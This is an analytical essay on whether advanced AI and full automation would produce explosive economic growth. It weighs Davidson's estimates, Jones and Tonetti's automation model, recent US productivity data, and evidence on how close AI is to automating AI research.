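Davidson explicitly allows for this. He starts with an 80% chance that robots able to replace any worker would tend to cause explosive growth, because he gives that much weight to theories in which ideas drive growth. He raises it to 90% because several other theories imply the same result, then cuts it back to 80% because all of them may fail once machines can fully replace people. A 25% chance of some unforeseen bottleneck brings it down to 60%. He also gives a 45% chance that AI able to do any remote job arrives by 2080. Multiplying 60% by 45% gives 27%, and a small allowance for other causes brings the total to about 30%.

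(Erdil and Besiroglu describe this 30% as conditional on advanced AI. In Davidson's own report it is the overall probability, and the conditional one is 60%.)

Ten percentage points seems too small a deduction. The theories that agree share many assumptions, including that output can be reinvested in more machines without hitting a new limit, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The 0.32 return to research comes from a period when research effort grew by a few per cent a year, but full automation might multiply that effort a thousandfold.

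Some evidence comes from before the modern period. Michael Kremer (1993) compared five regions cut off from each other since about 10,000 BCE, ranging from Eurasia to Flinders Island, near Tasmania. By 1500, their ranking by technology matched their ranking by initial population exactly, as the theory predicts. The probability of an exact match by chance is 1 in 120. But Davidson notes that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate, and five cases is a small sample.

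If Davidson's 80% were 50%, his conditional probability would fall from 60% to about 38%, and his overall figure from about 30% to 18%. Matching the middle of Clancy's range would require lowering the 80% to 20%, which would mean strongly distrusting theories that explain the past fairly well. Erdil and Besiroglu consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low if AI can do most or all tasks. Davidson says that on another day his overall figure might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

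Economists are still studying how much automation explosive growth would require. A review by Trammell and Korinek finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research alone might not. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a version of the partial-automation formula to set a ceiling on research, because the tasks left to people limit total research output however much computing power is available.

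In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. They find that fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

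## What economic data show about past automation and AI

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti estimate how much US growth since 1950 came from machines taking over work from people, then use the result to simulate the future. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford, not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report.) Their numbers changed substantially between January and March 2026, and they call the March draft preliminary too.

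### How much past growth came from automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, output requires a fixed set of tasks, and either a person or a machine can do each one. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, and any elasticity below 1 makes every task essential. The ρ in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula expresses the same property on a different scale. A ρ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, so Jones and Tonetti assume worse bottlenecks than a ρ of −1 implies.

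Part of their evidence for a value below 1 comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share on it as it got cheaper.

A firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. Automation therefore contributed most of past growth if the machines' later improvement is counted, and none of it otherwise.

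Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = b + s × g

Here b is baseline growth, which comes from people getting better at their tasks and from improvements that help whether a person or a machine does the work. The term s is capital's share of income, and g is how much faster machines improve than people. Official statistics show that total factor productivity (TFP) in US private business grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023 and that s averaged 0.35, but they don't report b or g.

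Finding those two requires a measurement and the assumption that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks still left to people. Jones and Tonetti base this assumption on Moravec's paradox, the observation that work that is hard for people, such as long calculations, tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

The researchers call their measurement of the pace of automation "heroic". They considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. It listed essential tasks and estimated how far each one had been automated in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share for private business as a whole was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, about 1.7% of the tasks not yet automated were automated each year.

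At an elasticity of 0.3, displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks raise the productivity of labour by 1.43 times the pace of automation, or about 2.4% a year. The actual rise was 2.3%, so b is about −0.1%. A value near zero is fairly plausible, since a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than in 1950. All of TFP growth then has to come from s × g, so g is about 3.6 percentage points a year.

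Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines took on no new tasks after 1950 but kept improving at their old ones. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42%, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. TFP growth would have been at least 87% lower.

The 87% figure is sensitive to the assumed elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.1, it drops to 57%. In a January talk, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 and got 134%, which means that productivity would have fallen without automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

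The finding that automation drove most growth depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the past pace of automation, which is a bigger worry than the elasticity. If the true pace was half that estimate, the lower limit on g falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The March draft leaves the lost growth blank for that case, but the formula would put the minimum loss at less than 4%.

### A steady past and a possible explosion

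If the finding is even roughly right, it weakens the usual interpretation of the record. It implies that automation can supply most of an economy's growth without raising the growth rate, and that growth would have nearly stopped without automation.

The question is then whether AI will change the pace of automation. If labour's share of income stays stable, the model's formula implies that 30% growth in output per worker requires machines to take over about 18% of the remaining tasks every year, roughly ten times the historical rate. In the computer industry, the fastest to automate of those Jones and Tonetti studied, the rate was 4.2% a year.

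Their simulations add the feedback loop between output and research. One continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Past pattern continues | Whole economy like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people (g) | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
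| Infinite income | After 2100, if machines can do every task | Around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income is a sign that a model is being used outside the range where it makes sense, but in the fast case growth would pass 30% some years earlier. The date deserves little weight because the simulation starts around 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, but actual growth was not that high.

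The slow case is a bigger problem for the objection than its 2.5% growth suggests. Jones and Tonetti model three versions of it: machines eventually do every task, people keep a share of tasks that shrinks towards zero, or people keep 3% of tasks forever. Growth explodes in the first version and falls to 0.5% a year in the last. But the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so an economist in 2100 could not tell them apart even with perfect output data. A record of steady growth is therefore weak evidence against a late explosion, though it is much better evidence against an early one.

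### Two critics who expect faster growth

Bottlenecks keep the simulated growth slow. Software is about 2% of US output, and with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, an infinite supply of it would raise output by under 1%. Jones and Tonetti value all cognitive tasks at a third of output, and infinite machine labour for those tasks would add about 19% at the same elasticity. These estimates leave out any effect on research.

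In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey considers the January draft a reasonable account of the past but unlikely to persuade anyone who expects AI to be different, because nothing in its model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also can't represent AI that improves AI in particular, because it treats all ideas as one stock. And it sets the productivity of research using decades of data, though AI may make it easier to search and recombine earlier work.

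Coey also suggests adding "digital labor", a stock of AI workers that grows with investment. This would change the model less than it seems to, because its machines can already fully replace people at any given task. The addition would matter, though, if one AI system can move onto many tasks at once, as Besiroglu expects. Clancy's argument about incentives counts against the point about aiming research at bottlenecks, and the measured 1.7% already includes the effect of firms' past efforts to do this. The doubt about the old data is harder to answer. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

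The Bayesian Investor blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The fastest case in Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May 2026 with revised simulations, reaches 13%, which the blogger dates to 2040. The blogger attributes nearly all of the gap to different assumptions about the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect AI whose learning carries over from one task to another.

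Jones and Tonetti name some jobs that people will probably keep for decades, such as rewiring an old building or calming a patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs economic growth depends on. That would require general-purpose robots by then, but the evidence offered is mostly about cognitive work, and its extension to physical work is only asserted. Bayesian Investor also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. That seems wrong if the next weak link is energy, as Bayesian Investor expects, because an energy shortage would hold back robots too.

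### Direct tests for an acceleration

The economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests for early signs of a take-off in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), such as whether productivity growth was speeding up and whether capital's share of income was rising. Five tests came out negative. The other two, including the one on capital's share, were positive, but the trends were so slow that extrapolating them put the take-off at about 2100.

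In a rough update using Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of US private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. Full automation would push the share close to 100%, and at that pace it would get there in about 2170. The share of income that goes to computers is falling, however, which is evidence against a take-off, at least one driven by cheap computing alone.

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019 to test which features of a job predicted its level of automation. The best predictors made sense in terms of traditional machinery and did not change over the twenty years. Scholl and Hanson found no sign of a revolution in either the kind or the amount of automation, and increases in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment.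 The data end three years before ChatGPT, so they are most useful as a baseline for detecting later changes.

### Productivity and the AI boom

US labour productivity (output per hour worked) has grown faster recently. It rose by 2.7% in 2024, according to Labor Department figures cited by Marketplace (2025), compared with 1% to 1.5% a year since the early 2000s. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that it rose by about 2.7% again in 2025. He told Fortune (2026) that the economy is entering a "harvest phase", in which earlier investment in AI starts to pay off, but he wants to see several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend.

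Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, doubt that AI explains much of the pickup in productivity growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they find only small effects on productivity so far and trace the pickup to causes older than the spread of generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues more bluntly in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that measured growth of roughly 2.5% no longer looks like a technology boom after adjusting for hours and for how intensively firms use their capacity. The timing also supports these doubts, because productivity grew about as fast in 2024 as in 2025, although AI was weaker in 2024 and fewer firms had adopted it.

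Brynjolfsson has bet Robert Gordon, an economist known for expecting slow growth, that US productivity growth in private business outside farming will average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Brynjolfsson had not claimed victory when Geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* described the terms, and three years remain. Either result would be little evidence for or against explosive growth, which is about eleven times as fast as even 2.7% a year.

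AI's effect on spending is easier to see. Spending on data centres and their equipment is now about 2.5% of US GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year, as Furman (2026) reports in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what GDP would have been if this investment had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra spending came to 1.3% of GDP, but most of it went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards US output. The boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

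These are increases in the *level* of GDP, built up since mid-2024, so even the larger one amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. They also come from demand, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive. Furman expects the gain to reverse if the boom ends. His simulation leaves out productivity benefits, which he thinks are beginning to appear but calls "debatable and not large".

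A paper quoted by the newsletter Import AI estimates the US AI sector's output at about $250 billion in 2025 and its growth, adjusted for quality, at 2,600% a year. The paper describes this growth as "largely invisible in conventional GDP statistics".

### How long the effects take

Small effects from AI in 2026 don't rule out large ones later. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist (2026), says that Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s and that electrification had transformed factories and cities about fifty years later. In his slides, Jones gives a similar fifty-year period for computers. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find suggestive evidence that generative AI is a technology of the same broad kind as electricity and computers and that it also improves the process of invention, so they expect productivity to grow faster in future.

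The lag between a technology's arrival and its effect on economic statistics is a fair defence, but it can excuse almost any lack of growth. A fifty-year lag from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would excuse flat statistics until 2072. The defence is also hard to reconcile with forecasts of explosive growth by 2040, which need AI to spread far faster than electricity did. Anyone who uses the lag to explain today's figures should say when they expect it to end.

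### How close AI is to full automation

Even without a lag, present data could not test the claim that full automation would cause explosive growth, because people still do much of the work. The gap between current and full automation has narrowed fastest in software and AI research. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a test in which an AI has to reproduce published research from its code and data. The success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure.

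Claude writes 80% of its own code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At difficult points in real research sessions, it matched a human researcher's judgement about what to do next 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This second measure may be more informative because coding tests don't capture the ability to choose the next step, although it comes from Anthropic's own experiment.

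The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that these trends will lead to a sudden jump. He observes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Anthropic's own chart of its work shows 0% at the highest level of automation. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task and leave them the work in between, which is hard to define but still essential. If he is right and some of that work always remains, the economy would resemble the version of Jones and Tonetti's model in which people keep 3% of the tasks. Growth would then eventually slow to the rate at which people improve.
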